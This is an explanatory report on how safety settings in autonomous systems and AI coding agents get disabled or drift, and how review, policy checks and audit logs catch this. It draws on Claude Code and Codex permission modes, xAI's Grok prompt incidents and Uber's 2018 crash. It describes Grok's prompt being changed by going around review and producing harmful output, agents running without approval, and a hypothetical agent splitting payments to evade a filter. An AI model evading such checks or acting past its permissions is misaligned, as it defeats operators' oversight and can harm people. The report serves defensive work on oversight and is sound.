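# How changes to safety settings in autonomous systems are reviewed, checked, alerted on and logged

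## What is a safety mode, and how does a system end up in the wrong one?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person directing each step, such as a self-driving car, the controller of a chemical plant, or a software agent. A software agent is a program built on an AI model that reads files and runs commands on a computer. Autonomous systems have safeguards that operators can usually adjust. A system's *safety mode* is the state that determines which safeguards are active and how strictly they act. A *safety setting* is a single configuration value that turns one safeguard on or off or changes its strength. A mode can depend on one setting or dozens.

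In a car, electronic stability control (ESC) brakes individual wheels to stop a skid. Many cars have an "ESC Off" button, because a driver stuck in deep snow may need the wheels to spin. The button is a safety setting, and its position determines the car's safety mode. NHTSA (2008), the US road-safety regulator, discussed ESC's automatic return to "On" at each ignition cycle in its response to petitions about the stability-control rule. If a driver forgets to turn ESC back on, this automatic return restores it the next time the car starts.

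Industrial plants have safety controllers, separate computers that shut a process down when pressure or temperature leaves its permitted range. Schneider Electric's Tricon controller has a physical key switch, and engineers can load new shutdown logic when the key is in the PROGRAM position. *Schneider Electric Triconex TriStation and Tricon Communication Module*, an advisory from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, repeats the manufacturer's recommendation that operator stations show an alarm whenever the key is in that position. The FBI recommends change management for the key positions of such controllers and regular audits of the physical keys.

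Software agents have similar modes. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* describes six for Claude Code, the company's programming agent. In `default` mode, labeled Manual in the product's menus, the agent can read files freely but must ask before most other actions. In `bypassPermissions` mode, it can do nearly everything without asking, and Anthropic recommends this mode only for isolated containers and virtual machines. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes two separate settings for Codex, OpenAI's programming agent. The sandbox mode limits what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask.

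### How a setting reaches a running machine

Configuration is the set of values that a program reads from outside its own code, so that operators can change its behaviour without rewriting it. Most of it sits in text files, with a key and its value on each line. Companies usually keep these files in a repository, which preserves every earlier version. *Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that large cloud services deploy hundreds of configuration changes a day.

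An engineer starts a change by editing a copy of the file and proposing the new version. A colleague reads the *diff*, the line-by-line difference between old and new, and approves it or sends it back. An approved change enters the *CI/CD pipeline*, the automated steps that test it and install it on the *production* machines, the ones that do the real work. CI/CD stands for continuous integration and continuous deployment. *Mitigating Configuration Differences Between Development and Production Environments* (Nazário, Bonifácio and Pinto, 2025) explains that in continuous integration, team members merge their work frequently, and in continuous deployment, software then distributes the result automatically. The pipeline may include *policy checks*, automated rules that reject or flag a forbidden setting. It then copies the new version to the production machines, often a few at a time.

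Finally, the program on each machine has to read the file and act on it. Some programs read it only at startup. According to Anthropic, Claude Code reloads most edits during a session but reads certain keys only at the start, so a session can keep using an old value after the file has changed.

### Declared and effective configuration

Reviewers mostly see the *declared configuration*, which is what is written in the settings files or documents. People's safety depends on the *effective configuration*, which is what the running system does given its defaults, overrides, code version and surroundings.

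Overrides are the most common reason a system runs in a different mode from the one someone set. OpenAI's *Config basics* lists six levels at which Codex looks for a value, from command-line options, through project, profile, user and system files, down to the built-in defaults. Codex uses the value from the highest level that supplies one, so a strict setting in the user's file has no effect if a trusted project's file contains a looser one. According to OpenAI, an organisation can also set limits above all six levels, and if a user's value breaks one of them, Codex substitutes a compatible value and notifies the user.

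If no file sets a value, the system uses a default, and defaults vary. A Claude Code session without a chosen mode can start in Manual or in auto mode, in which a second AI model reviews the agent's actions in place of the user. Which one it starts in depends on the subscription plan, the software version, how the user launches the program, and whether the program could fetch its feature flags (switches that Anthropic controls remotely).

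The same line in a settings file can also have different effects in different versions of the software. Before version 2.1.257 of Claude Code, `bypassPermissions` took effect from any settings file. In current versions, a project file can no longer switch it on, and the session starts in Manual instead. Two machines with identical project files can therefore run in different modes, one in `bypassPermissions` and the other in Manual. The effect of a setting can also depend on other settings. Codex has a network proxy that restricts which sites the agent may reach. OpenAI notes that the proxy setting does nothing when network access is off, and that outbound traffic is unrestricted when access is on and the proxy is off, so a reader who sees only the proxy line can't tell which case applies. Codex's Linux sandbox may also not work inside a container if the host blocks the operating-system functions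 it needs.

A system *fails closed* if on an error it stops or restricts itself, and *fails open* if it carries on without the safeguard. The automatic reviewer in Codex fails closed, so an action does not run if the review session breaks down or its answer is unreadable. Claude Code can fail either way. Anthropic states that an unattended run generally skips a broken settings file or value and continues with the rest. If the broken file held a rule forbidding some command, the run continues without that rule, which is failing open. If it held only a permission, the result is stricter than intended. For some settings that an organisation manages centrally, an invalid entry makes the program fall back to a stricter value. When a system fails closed, a misspelt word can halt useful work, so designers who care most about keeping a service running tend to choose failing open.

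### Eight servers and one file

A small constructed example makes it possible to compare faults and controls on equal terms. The company in it is invented. It runs software agents that process suppliers' invoices: they read incoming mail, update the accounts and prepare payments. The agents run on eight servers, and all eight take their safety settings from one file:

```
action_filter:   enforce     # enforce, log_only or off
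network:         none        # none or open
human_approval:  required    # required or off
monitor:         on          # on or off
```

The action filter compares each action an agent proposes with a list of forbidden ones. Under `enforce` it blocks a match, and under `log_only` it records the match and lets the action through. The network setting controls whether agents can reach the internet. Human approval means an employee must confirm each payment. The monitor is a separate program that checks the agents' records and reports suspicious behaviour. The values shown are what the company intends for production.

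Seven kinds of fault can leave these servers with less protection than the work requires.

An *open edit* is a reviewed change that plainly turns a safeguard off. The filter has been blocking legitimate exports of invoices, and an engineer proposes to relax it. The diff consists of two lines:

```
- action_filter:   enforce
+ action_filter:   log_only
```

A colleague approves it along with other work, and within the hour all eight servers let forbidden actions through.

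An *indirect change* alters the safety mode without altering the safeguard's line in the settings file. For example, a developer renames the setting `human_approval` to `approval_policy` in the agent program, but the settings file keeps the old name. The program ignores names it does not know, finds no value for the new one and applies its default, which is `off`. Changing a default can have the same effect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August 14, 2026, new sessions on several plans would start in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had set another mode. A user's safety mode could therefore change while their settings file stayed the same. This example does not show a loss of protection, since Anthropic gave notice and argues from its own tests that auto mode is at least as safe as manual approval.

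Someone who alters a setting in production without passing through review makes an *unreviewed change*. At two in the morning a supplier's document server stops responding to the company's usual import. The operator on duty logs in to server 5 and sets `network: open` there, so that the agents can download the invoices themselves. The file in the repository still has `none`. Such a difference between the approved configuration and the one in production is called *drift*. (An unauthorised edit of this type changed the instructions of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.)

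A *partial rollout* leaves some machines running different code or settings from the rest. Suppose version 4 of the agent program introduces the action filter, and server 8 is down for maintenance during the release. It comes back running version 3, which has no filter and ignores the line about it in the settings file. All eight servers have the same correct settings file, but server 8 runs without the filter. A server that missed an update also set off the trading firm Knight Capital's losses in 2012.

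In a *false declaration*, the declared configuration has the safeguard on, but the safeguard is not in effect. For example, if the monitor's password for the record store expires, the monitor process keeps running and the file still has `monitor: on`, but the monitor receives no records and so sends no reports. Xiang, Mugnier and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Access-Control Configuration Changes for Web Applications*, found a real case in a published package of Drupal, a program for managing websites. An administrator had added a rule to block public access to database files. The rule covered names ending in `.sql` but not the compressed `.sql.gz`, so anyone could access a copy of the database that included administrators' account data. An indirect change also leaves the file incorrect, so the two categories overlap. However, an indirect change involves an edit that someone could have caught,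 while a false declaration may have been wrong from the start.

The *forgotten bypass* starts as a sensible decision. The company moves its accounts to a new database over a weekend. Thousands of test payments would each need a confirmation, so the team sets `human_approval: off` through the normal procedure, with a note to restore it on Monday. The engineer who wrote the note is ill on Monday, and five months later the setting is still off. Stability control in a car turns back on when the car is restarted, but a setting in a file stays off until someone changes it, unless somebody has built in an expiry date.

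The last case is the *approved mistake*, in which everyone concerned agrees to switch off a safeguard and misjudges the danger. For example, the finance department, the engineers and the security officer conclude that human approval is unnecessary because the filter already blocks any payment above a fixed limit. None of them considers that an agent might split one large payment into forty small ones. Another example is Uber's decision, before the fatal crash of 2018, to run its test cars without the manufacturer's emergency braking.

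Comparing declared with effective configuration does not detect the open edit, the forgotten bypass or the approved mistake, because in all three the safeguard is off both in the file and on the servers. The comparison can expose the other four cases, but it can catch the monitor with the expired password only if it tests whether reports still arrive, rather than just whether the process is on.

### Why a missing safeguard is quiet

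After any of these events, the company's agents process invoices much as they did before. They may even work faster, since nothing blocks them and nobody has to confirm a payment. A safeguard is needed in rare situations, and until one arises, its absence causes no error messages or complaints.

Xu, Jin and colleagues (2016), in *Early Detection of Configuration Errors to Reduce Failure Damage*, studied a similar problem in ordinary software. They examined settings for error handling, backup and recovery in six widely used systems. Depending on the system, between 14.0% and 93.2% of these settings were not checked for correctness at startup, so a wrong value would show up only when the program tried to use it, for instance when a component had failed and the standby was supposed to take over. At a US storage company, errors that stayed hidden past startup made up 47.6% of customers' configuration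 issues but 75% of the severe ones. The errors in that study were mostly values that the program could not use, such as the path of a file that did not exist. A disabled safeguard is even harder to notice, because `human_approval: off` is a valid value and passes a correctness check.

By contrast, people notice at once when settings are too strict. Xiang and colleagues write that when a system wrongly denies someone access, that person complains and an administrator fixes the rule, whereas excessive permissions often last until a review, a simulated attack or a real one exposes them. They tested 193 public configurations of common web applications and found 168 new vulnerabilities in 72 of them. The maintainers had confirmed 54 of the vulnerabilities by the time of publication.

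Much of the available evidence on how often production systems differ from what their owners believe comes from comparing production with development environments, where engineers build and test. Nazário and colleagues interviewed 17 practitioners from 17 companies. Six still configured environments by hand, and four reported data or settings that were inconsistent between the two environments. Asked whether their countermeasures were sufficient, five said yes, five said partly, four said no and three gave no clear view. One interviewee described fixing a problem by hand first and adding the fix to the automated scripts afterwards, which leaves a period of drift every time. The sample is small and was recruited largely through acquaintances and social media. All the interviewees' companies had adopted, or were adopting, automated descriptions of their infrastructure, so firms without such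 automation may well do worse.

Testing before release only partly solves the problem. *Failures and Fixes* (2020), a study of how organisations respond to software incidents, observed that test environments often lack the scale of production and do not always exercise the unusual error states that occur there, which are the states in which many safeguards matter. Collections of reported faults also do not show how often safeguards are disabled. *Rethinking Software Misconfigurations in the Real World* (2024) sorted 772 configuration problems from online platforms into four root causes, but people post on such platforms when something has stopped working, and a safeguard that is silently off gives them no reason to post.

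People often turn off an agent's approval step on purpose. Anthropic reports that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode. Some of these presumably run inside isolated containers, as the documentation advises, and Anthropic published the figure while arguing for a different default. Still, so many sessions deliberately run without approval that a forgotten bypass would not stand out.

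### Where the controls sit, and how to measure them

Six controls can intervene between the first proposal of a change and the investigation of its consequences.

| Moment | Control | What it examines |
|---|---|---|
| Before approval | Review of the change | The diff and the stated reason for it |
| In the CI/CD pipeline | Policy check | The values in the proposed files |
| During release | Gradual release | The behaviour of the first few machines to receive the change |
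| When the program starts | Startup verification | The configuration in effect on that machine |
| While the system runs | Alerts | Changes to settings, and drift |
| After an incident, or in an audit | Audit log | The record of who changed what, and when |

An unreviewed change on server 5 bypasses the safeguards in the first three rows. The monitor's password may expire months after the last restart, too late for the safeguard in the fourth row to catch it.

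Controls can be compared on four measures. *Coverage* is the share of dangerous configurations that a control detects. *Detection delay* is the time from when a dangerous configuration takes effect in production to when a responsible person learns of it; a control that stops the change before release has a delay of zero. For a forgotten bypass, it makes sense to measure the delay from when its temporary purpose ends, which in the example is the Monday after the database move. A *false alarm* is a flag or alert on a configuration that is not dangerous, such as `log_only` on a test machine that handles no real invoices. *Precision* is the share of alerts that concern a dangerous configuration.

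Coverage and precision have different denominators:

coverage = dangerous configurations detected / all dangerous configurations

precision = alerts on dangerous configurations / all alerts

Suppose the invented company has 20 dangerous configurations in a year, and one of its controls raises 150 alerts. Fifteen of the alerts each identify a different dangerous configuration, and the other 135 are false alarms. The control's coverage is 15/20, or 75%, and its precision is 15/150, or 10%. The company can work out the precision from its own records if someone judges every alert. It can't work out the coverage that way, because nobody has a list of the five configurations that went unnoticed. The usual solution is to plant faults and count how many the control finds. Xiang and colleagues tested their own tool this way. The tool compares the requests a website allows before and after a change.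 It revealed up to 80% of the effects of the planted changes when they fed it users' past requests, and all of them when they generated requests to cover the possible combinations of user, file and action.

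## What does a reviewer catch by reading the change?

Change review is the first of the six controls, so a fault caught here never reaches a production machine. But the reviewer can judge only what is in the diff, and many dangerous changes barely show up there.

### How a change gets approved

Suppose the invoice company keeps its repository on GitHub, a code hosting service. An engineer creates a *branch*, which is a separate copy of the files, and edits it. The engineer then opens a *pull request*, a proposal to merge the branch into the main version. GitHub shows the diff, which includes only the files the engineer changed. It marks removed lines with a minus sign and added lines with a plus sign, and shows a few unchanged lines around them for context.

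A file named CODEOWNERS lists who is responsible for what:

```
/agent/                      @agent-developers
/settings/production.yaml    @safety-team
/CODEOWNERS                  @safety-team
```

When a pull request changes a file listed in CODEOWNERS, GitHub requests a review from that file's owners. Without an entry for CODEOWNERS itself, an engineer could remove the safety team's ownership in a change that the team never sees.

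The list alone only produces review requests. To make approval mandatory, an administrator turns the main version into a *protected branch*, which blocks direct edits and allows a pull request to be merged only once it has the required approvals. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, so this creates a *two-person rule*, under which nobody can get a change into production alone.

The rule that someone other than the author must approve a change has well-known gaps. An engineer can get a harmless version approved and then edit it, unless the administrator has set approvals to lapse when the content changes. Administrators can often bypass the rule. If an engineer asks a software agent to write a change and then approves it, the record shows an author and a reviewer, but only one person has read the change.

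Companies also need a way to make urgent changes when no reviewer is awake. With an *emergency override*, the engineer on duty can merge without approval, the system notifies the owners, and one of them reviews the change afterwards. The operator who set `network: open` on server 5 at two in the morning instead logged in to the server, where branch protection has no effect. A quick override would have left a diff for someone to read at nine o'clock. If a company makes its override too cumbersome, it can expect more unreviewed changes like this one.

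### The same change in two kinds of diff

In the open edit, the safety team receives a request with this diff:

```
  settings/production.yaml
- action_filter:   enforce
+ action_filter:   log_only
  network:         none
  human_approval:  required
```

A reviewer who knows what `log_only` means can see that the filter will stop blocking, but still has to decide whether the reason justifies that. An exception for the blocked invoice exports would have solved the problem without turning off blocking for everything else.

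The indirect change, in which a developer renames `human_approval`, looks like this:

```
  agent/settings.py
- approval = settings.get("human_approval", "off")
+ approval = settings.get("approval_policy", "off")
```

The function `settings.get` looks up a name in the settings file and returns the fallback value after the comma, here `off`, if the name is missing. The edit looks like tidying. To see the danger, a reviewer would have to notice the unchanged fallback value, then open `production.yaml`, which is not in the diff, and find that it still uses the old name. The safety team isn't asked to review the edit because the edit changes nothing in the team's file.

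A pipeline can make the danger visible by starting the old and the new version of the program with the production settings file. Each version prints the values it has arrived at and where they came from, and the reviewer reads the difference between the two printouts:

```
  effective configuration
  action_filter:    enforce    production.yaml
  network:          none       production.yaml
- human_approval:   required   production.yaml
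+ approval_policy:  off        built-in default
  monitor:          on         production.yaml
```

Reviewers can now spot the rename as easily as the open edit. The company can also require the safety team's approval whenever this printout changes, whichever file caused the change.

The method requires the program to report its own settings and the pipeline to start two versions for every change. The printout describes the pipeline's test machine, so it would show `action_filter: enforce` even while server 8 was still running version 3, which has no filter. It would also show `monitor: on` after the monitor's password had expired. Xiang and colleagues' tool for websites avoids part of this problem because it compares a site's behaviour and can detect a loss of protection even if every printed value stays the same.

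### What reviewers find in experiments

For *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Security Code Review* (2013), Edmundson and colleagues hired 30 developers to review a small web application with seven known vulnerabilities. On average the developers found between two and three, and none found all seven. More experienced developers were not reliably better. Developers who reported more real vulnerabilities also tended to report more false ones, so their results may differ partly because some reviewers report problems more readily than others.

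Braz and colleagues (2021), in *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, had 146 people review code that failed to check its input safely, a common and well-understood flaw. Of these participants, 105 had at least three years of professional experience. Many who missed the flaw at first found it once the researchers told them the code had a vulnerability, but 60 participants (41%) still did not find it.

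A reviewer's instructions make a large difference. In *Less is More* (2022), a later experiment with 150 participants, Braz and colleagues found that asking reviewers to focus on security made them eight times as likely to detect the vulnerability. Adding a security checklist brought no significant further gain, even when the researchers had tailored it to the change.

The order of files can also affect which defects a reviewer finds. In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan and colleagues (2022) planted two defects in separate files and switched the files' positions between groups of reviewers, with 106 participants in total. The odds of finding one defect were 64% lower when its file came last, but position made no difference for the other.

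These experiments tested flaws in code, so their miss rates don't carry over directly to safety settings. The change from `enforce` to `log_only` is easier to notice than a missing input check, while the renamed key is closer to the experimental tasks, because the reviewer has to think of something that isn't on the screen. The experiments also didn't reproduce the pressure of deadlines and waiting colleagues. They still support two easy measures. A company can require a separate pull request for edits to safety settings, so that they don't appear last among forty files, and it can ask the reviewer directly whether the change weakens a safeguard.

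Language models now do some of this reading. In *How I used o3 to find CVE-2025-37899* (2025), security researcher Sean Heelan first tested whether OpenAI's o3 model could find a flaw he already knew of in the Linux kernel's file-sharing code. Over 100 runs on the same code, the model reported the flaw 8 times and reported 28 flaws that did not exist, so 22% of its reports were correct. In *Finding vulnerabilities in modern web apps using Claude Code and OpenAI Codex* (2025), the security company Semgrep ran two programming agents on 11 open-source web applications. Claude Code found 46 real vulnerabilities, which made up 14% of its reports, and Codex found 21, which made up 18%. Repeating the same request on the same code could produce a different number of findings.

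Both tests had the models search existing code instead of reviewing a diff, and both used 2025 models that have since been replaced, so the percentages are a poor guide to current systems. Still, results varied between runs, so a single reading in which a model finds no problem is weak evidence that a change is safe. Repeated readings raise coverage but also produce more false alarms for someone to sort through. A model may also help with the renamed key. It can search the whole repository for `human_approval`, which a busy reviewer may well not do, and report that `production.yaml` still uses the old name.

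### Grok's prompt and the way around review

In 2025, Elon Musk's AI company xAI had three incidents with the *system prompt* of its chatbot Grok. A system prompt is a set of instructions that the operator places before every conversation. It works much like a settings file, since adding one sentence can change what the chatbot refuses or ignores for every user.

The February incident began with an instruction to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that xAI's co-founder Igor Babuschkin said an employee, thinking it would help, had made the change without asking anyone for confirmation. Users could read Grok's prompt, and several spotted the new line and posted it. xAI then removed the line. Babuschkin took this as a sign that the system was working.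 Publishing the prompt helped people detect the fault, but only after it had reached production.

On May 14, at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, someone changed the prompt of the Grok bot that answers posts on X. The bot began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the name of a streaming service. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes xAI's statement that its existing review process for prompt changes "was circumvented in this incident". At least one person could therefore change production without going through review. A protected branch would prevent this only if the bot took its prompt solely from that branch.

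xAI promised three measures, which Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* lists. It would publish its system prompts on GitHub so that the public could comment on every change, add checks to stop employees from modifying the prompt without review, and set up a team to watch around the clock for bad answers that automated systems had missed.

Less than two months later, Grok was posting antisemitic replies and calling itself "MechaHitler". Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI traced this to an update of "an upstream code path" at about 11 pm on July 7. By xAI's account, the code update indirectly changed the model's instructions by bringing a set of deprecated ones back into use. xAI's team noticed the bad replies the next morning, but the update was live for 16 hours before the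 company disabled the bot.

The public prompts did not help outsiders find the cause. On July 10, Simon Willison, an independent AI researcher, guessed that the fault lay in two passages of the published prompt, one of which told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. Two days later xAI named different lines. Willison found that one of them, about not being afraid to offend people, had never appeared in the published history, so the live prompt had contained text that the repository lacked. He recommended that xAI update the repository automatically whenever a new prompt goes live, instead of manually.

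xAI did keep publishing for a while. When it adjusted Grok 4's prompts that same month, it put the changes on GitHub, where Willison could read them as diffs. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) found prompts for Grok 4, Grok 3 and the X bot in the repository that November, while DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba had published none for their leading systems. But in September 2026, the GitHub page of xAI gave November 18, 2025 as the date of the repository's last update. xAI's *Grok Voice 3.0*, a product page, dates the announcement of Grok 4.6 to August 12, 2026. Either the published prompts stayed correct through ten months and at least one new model, or the repository no longer matches production. An outside reader can't tell which.

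Outsiders have even less evidence about the internal checks and the monitoring team. Liberal.gr's *TechCrunch*, a Greek summary of American press coverage, reports that an unnamed former employee called safety a dead area at xAI in early 2026. This account is second-hand and is not specifically about the monitoring team.

Anthropic also publishes the system prompts of its Claude chatbot on a web page. Willison (2026), in *Claude system prompts as a git timeline*, converted that page into dated file versions so that anyone can read each revision as a diff. Like xAI's repository, these versions show what the company declares.

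### Uber's test car in Tempe

A change can also be dangerous even when all the right people have handled it. On the evening of March 18, 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was testing as a self-driving car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The main source on the crash is the accident report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents.

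The car came from the factory with a system that warns the driver of a collision and brakes if the driver does not react. It was active when a person drove and switched off whenever Uber's computer took control. Volvo had made this arrangement possible, and both companies gave technical reasons for it. The Volvo and Uber radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and the brake unit could not choose between commands from two systems.

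Uber's own software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required a deceleration of more than 7 metres per second squared, about 0.71 g, or a very abrupt change in deceleration. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second, which Uber called *action suppression*. During that second the software checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path, and the operator in the driver's seat could take over. The car gave no sound or light to alert her that the second had begun. Afterwards, the car braked if braking within those limits could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and began to slow gradually, without using its full permitted braking to soften the impact. Uber told investigators that it had introduced action suppression because of false alarms, in which the software detected a hazard that did not exist and might have made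 the car swerve or brake violently.

Volvo later simulated how its own system would have responded. The table combines the recorded events with the simulated ones.

| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Uber's system detects the pedestrian and takes her for a vehicle |
| 2.5 | Volvo's warning would have sounded (simulation) |
| 1.4 | Volvo's automatic braking would have begun (simulation) |
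| 1.2 | Uber's system recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends, and the operator hears an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator begins to steer, at 39 mph |

Volvo simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result, and its model assumed the sensors worked perfectly. However, the British testing organisation Thatcham Research recreated the crash on a closed course with a standard XC90 and a dummy. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

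The mistake was in Uber's reasoning about risk, where each safeguard seemed unnecessary because of another one. Uber turned off Volvo's automatic braking because its own software was driving, and let that software wait a second before braking because the operator was watching. Reading the settings more carefully would not have caught this, because nobody had misread them. Comparing cars would not have helped either, since Uber's whole fleet of 2017 XC90s ran the same system, according to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

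Uber had evidence that the operator was an unreliable backup. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its rule against using phones, mostly by checking video after someone had reported a possible violation. In the autumn of 2017 it also cut the crew from two people to one, partly to put more cars on the road. The operator in Tempe was streaming a television show on her phone throughout the trip, and she looked down for about a third of the time the car was moving. Uber's cars had driven the route about 50,000 times. Operators knew that people crossed that kind of road outside crosswalks, and Uber trained them for it, but the software had no provision for pedestrians who did so.

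The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and react. It listed Uber's inadequate procedures for assessing safety risks among the contributing factors. Uber had no safety division and no manager whose only job was to assess the risk of testing on public roads. The investigators accepted that a pause before braking could be technically reasonable, and that Uber had disabled Volvo's system in response to real technical problems. They objected that Uber had switched it off without replacing its "full capabilities". In some respects, Uber's software was worse at avoiding collisions than Volvo's system.

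Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. In those nine months or so, it worked with Volvo to resolve the incompatibility that had justified switching off Volvo's warning and braking under computer control. Engineers changed the frequency of Uber's radars and decided which system has priority when both command emergency braking, so Volvo's systems could stay on. Uber also removed action suppression, let the car brake as hard as permitted even when that could only soften a collision, and put a second person back in the car. Uber reported no increase in false alarms, but the cars now drove at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop, against up to 45 mph before, which weakens that evidence.

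Uber also set up a safety department separate from the teams that develop and test the cars. Of Uber's changes, this one is the most relevant to review, because a reviewer from the same project tends to share the team's assumptions, and their approval mainly confirms that the team intends the change. An outside reviewer can ask what the safeguard does now and what will do each of those things once it is off. In the invented company, that question might have exposed the flaw in dropping human approval, since nothing would replace the employee who notices forty small payments to the same supplier.

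### The seven faults under review

A reviewer's mistaken objection is also a false alarm, but each one usually leads to only a conversation and a few hours' delay. Reading the changes takes more time overall, because the two-person rule applies to harmless changes as well as dangerous ones. After a change has merged, reviewers get another chance to catch it only if someone proposes another edit to the same lines.

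| Fault | What the reviewer sees | What review can do |
|---|---|---|
| Open edit | The safeguard's line, before and after | Stop it, if the reviewer reads that line and asks whether the reason is good enough |
| Indirect change | An edit in some other file | Often miss it in an ordinary diff; a diff of the effective configuration makes it plain |
| Unreviewed change | Nothing | Nothing directly, though a quick emergency override gives people less reason to go around review |
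| Partial rollout | A correct change | Nothing, because the fault arises during installation |
| False declaration | A line that looks right | Sometimes catch a rule that is wrong from the start, such as one that forgets `.sql.gz`, but not a password that expires later |
| Forgotten bypass | A switch-off with a good reason | Approve it and insist on an expiry date; if nobody restores the setting, no new diff appears |
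| Approved mistake | A switch-off with a convincing reason | Confirm that the team intends it; an outside reviewer who asks what replaces the safeguard has a better chance of stopping it |

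## What can an automated check block before release?

A program that compares every setting with a list will catch a `log_only` that a tired reviewer could overlook, and it can halt the pipeline until someone corrects the file. Companies often run such programs before anyone reads the diff. *Configuration Validation with Large Language Models* (Lian, Chen and colleagues, 2023) describes the usual order as checks on the values, then tests, then human review.

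Checks differ in how much of the system they run. A *text rule* reads the settings file and finishes in seconds. A *configuration test* starts all or part of the software with the new settings, which can take minutes or hours. A *behavioural test* also gives the running system an input that the safeguard must stop, so someone has to build a test environment where a failure does no harm.

### Rules on the text of a setting

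*Policy as code* is the practice of writing a company's rules about settings as a program, which the pipeline runs on every change. For the invoice company, the program can be short:

```
required = {
    "action_filter":   "enforce",
    "network":         "none",
    "human_approval":  "required",
    "monitor":         "on",
}

for name, value in required.items():
    if settings.get(name) != value:
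        reject(name + " must be " + value + " in production")
```

The open edit sets `action_filter` to `log_only`, so the pipeline stops and the engineer sees which line to fix. The rule also rejects the file if someone deletes that line, because `settings.get` then returns no value instead of `enforce`.

An engineer might instead list forbidden values, for example by rejecting the file if `human_approval` equals the text `"off"`. The file is in YAML, a common format for settings, and many programs that read YAML convert an unquoted `off` into the logical value false. False does not equal the text `"off"`, so the rule can accept the unsafe setting without any warning. The rule above has the same problem with `monitor: on`, but there the mismatch blocks a correct file, so someone will notice on the first day and put the value in quotation marks.

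Even a working version of this rule misses four of the seven faults, because they do not change the file in the repository. These are the renamed key, the operator's edit on server 5, the old program on server 8 and the monitor's expired password.

*Schema validation* can catch one of these. A schema lists the names a file may contain, with the type and permitted values of each. It rejects a misspelling such as `enforced` but accepts `log_only`, which is a legitimate value on a test machine. It can catch the renamed key if the developers generate the schema from the agent program. The new version's schema then contains `approval_policy` and no `human_approval`, so the old settings file fails the check, provided the schema rejects unknown names or requires the new one. Many schemas do neither by default. If an employee maintains the schema by hand next to the settings file, both keep the old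 name and the file passes.

Text rules can also run at deployment. Kubernetes, a widely used system for running programs across many machines, has *admission controllers*, which examine requests to create or change something in the cluster and can refuse them. The rules then apply even to a change that skipped the pipeline, provided it goes through Kubernetes. They don't apply if an operator logs in to server 5 and edits the file by hand. The administrator also has to decide whether Kubernetes should refuse or accept a request when an external admission check doesn't respond. Refusing it may delay an urgent repair, while accepting it lets the change through unchecked.

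A strict rule needs a way to make exceptions, since the company did have a good reason to switch off human approval during its database move. The safety team can keep approved exceptions in a separate file:

```
- setting:  human_approval
  value:    "off"
  expires:  2026-03-09
  reason:   test payments during the database move
```

From that Monday, the pipeline rejects the settings file again. It also blocks every other change to production settings until someone restores approval or renews the exception, so the bypass is hard to forget. But the pipeline runs only when somebody proposes a change. If nobody proposes one for five months, the expiry date has no effect during that time, so the company should also run the rule on the current file every night.

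The check's rules also need protection. If the pipeline reads them from the engineer's own branch, the engineer can switch off a safeguard and delete the rule against doing so in a single pull request. The pipeline should read the rules from the protected main branch, and the safety team should own the rules file.

### A scan of 3,171 agent repositories

Text rules are practical to run on thousands of projects. For *Scanning the Harness* (2026), Kapner, Soceanu and colleagues scanned public GitHub repositories that configure AI coding agents. They started with 9,295 candidates and kept 3,171 after removing duplicates and repositories with few or no agent files. Of these, 2,660 were assembled setups, which combine at least two kinds of component, such as permission settings and tool declarations. The other 511 were collections of *skills*, packages of instructions and scripts that an agent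 can load for a particular task.

Three of the problems Kapner and colleagues counted concern security. The most common of the three was an *unpinned* tool package, which is one listed without a version number. Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), and a settings file names the package that provides each tool. If a package is unpinned, the same file can start different code next month. They found this problem in 260 setups, which is 9.8% of the total and 24.5% of the 1,063 setups with any MCP configuration.

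In 67 setups, the settings gave the agent broad permission to run commands. For example, `Bash(python:*)` lets the agent start any Python program. In 101 setups, a skill approved tools broadly in advance. Claude Code applies such an approval only until the user's next message, but other agents may treat it differently. In total, 409 setups (15.4%) had at least one of these problems, and some had more than one.

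That is the share of setups with something to review, and the share of unsafe ones may be much smaller. Kapner and colleagues read declarations in files but did not observe anyone running an agent with them. A broad permission matters less inside an isolated container without passwords or customer data. Their search also favoured repositories that advertise agent tools, so private company settings may differ.

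The number of flagged setups depended heavily on the choice of rules. The counts below include three formatting problems, such as a missing description, so the last count is higher than 409.

| Stage | Setups flagged | Removed at this stage |
|---|---|---|
| All 31 candidate rules | 678 (25.5%) | |
| Only the six selected rules | 503 (18.9%) | 175 |
| After correcting an error about the `find` command | 488 (18.3%) | 15 |
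| After judging individual cases | 475 (17.9%) | 13 |

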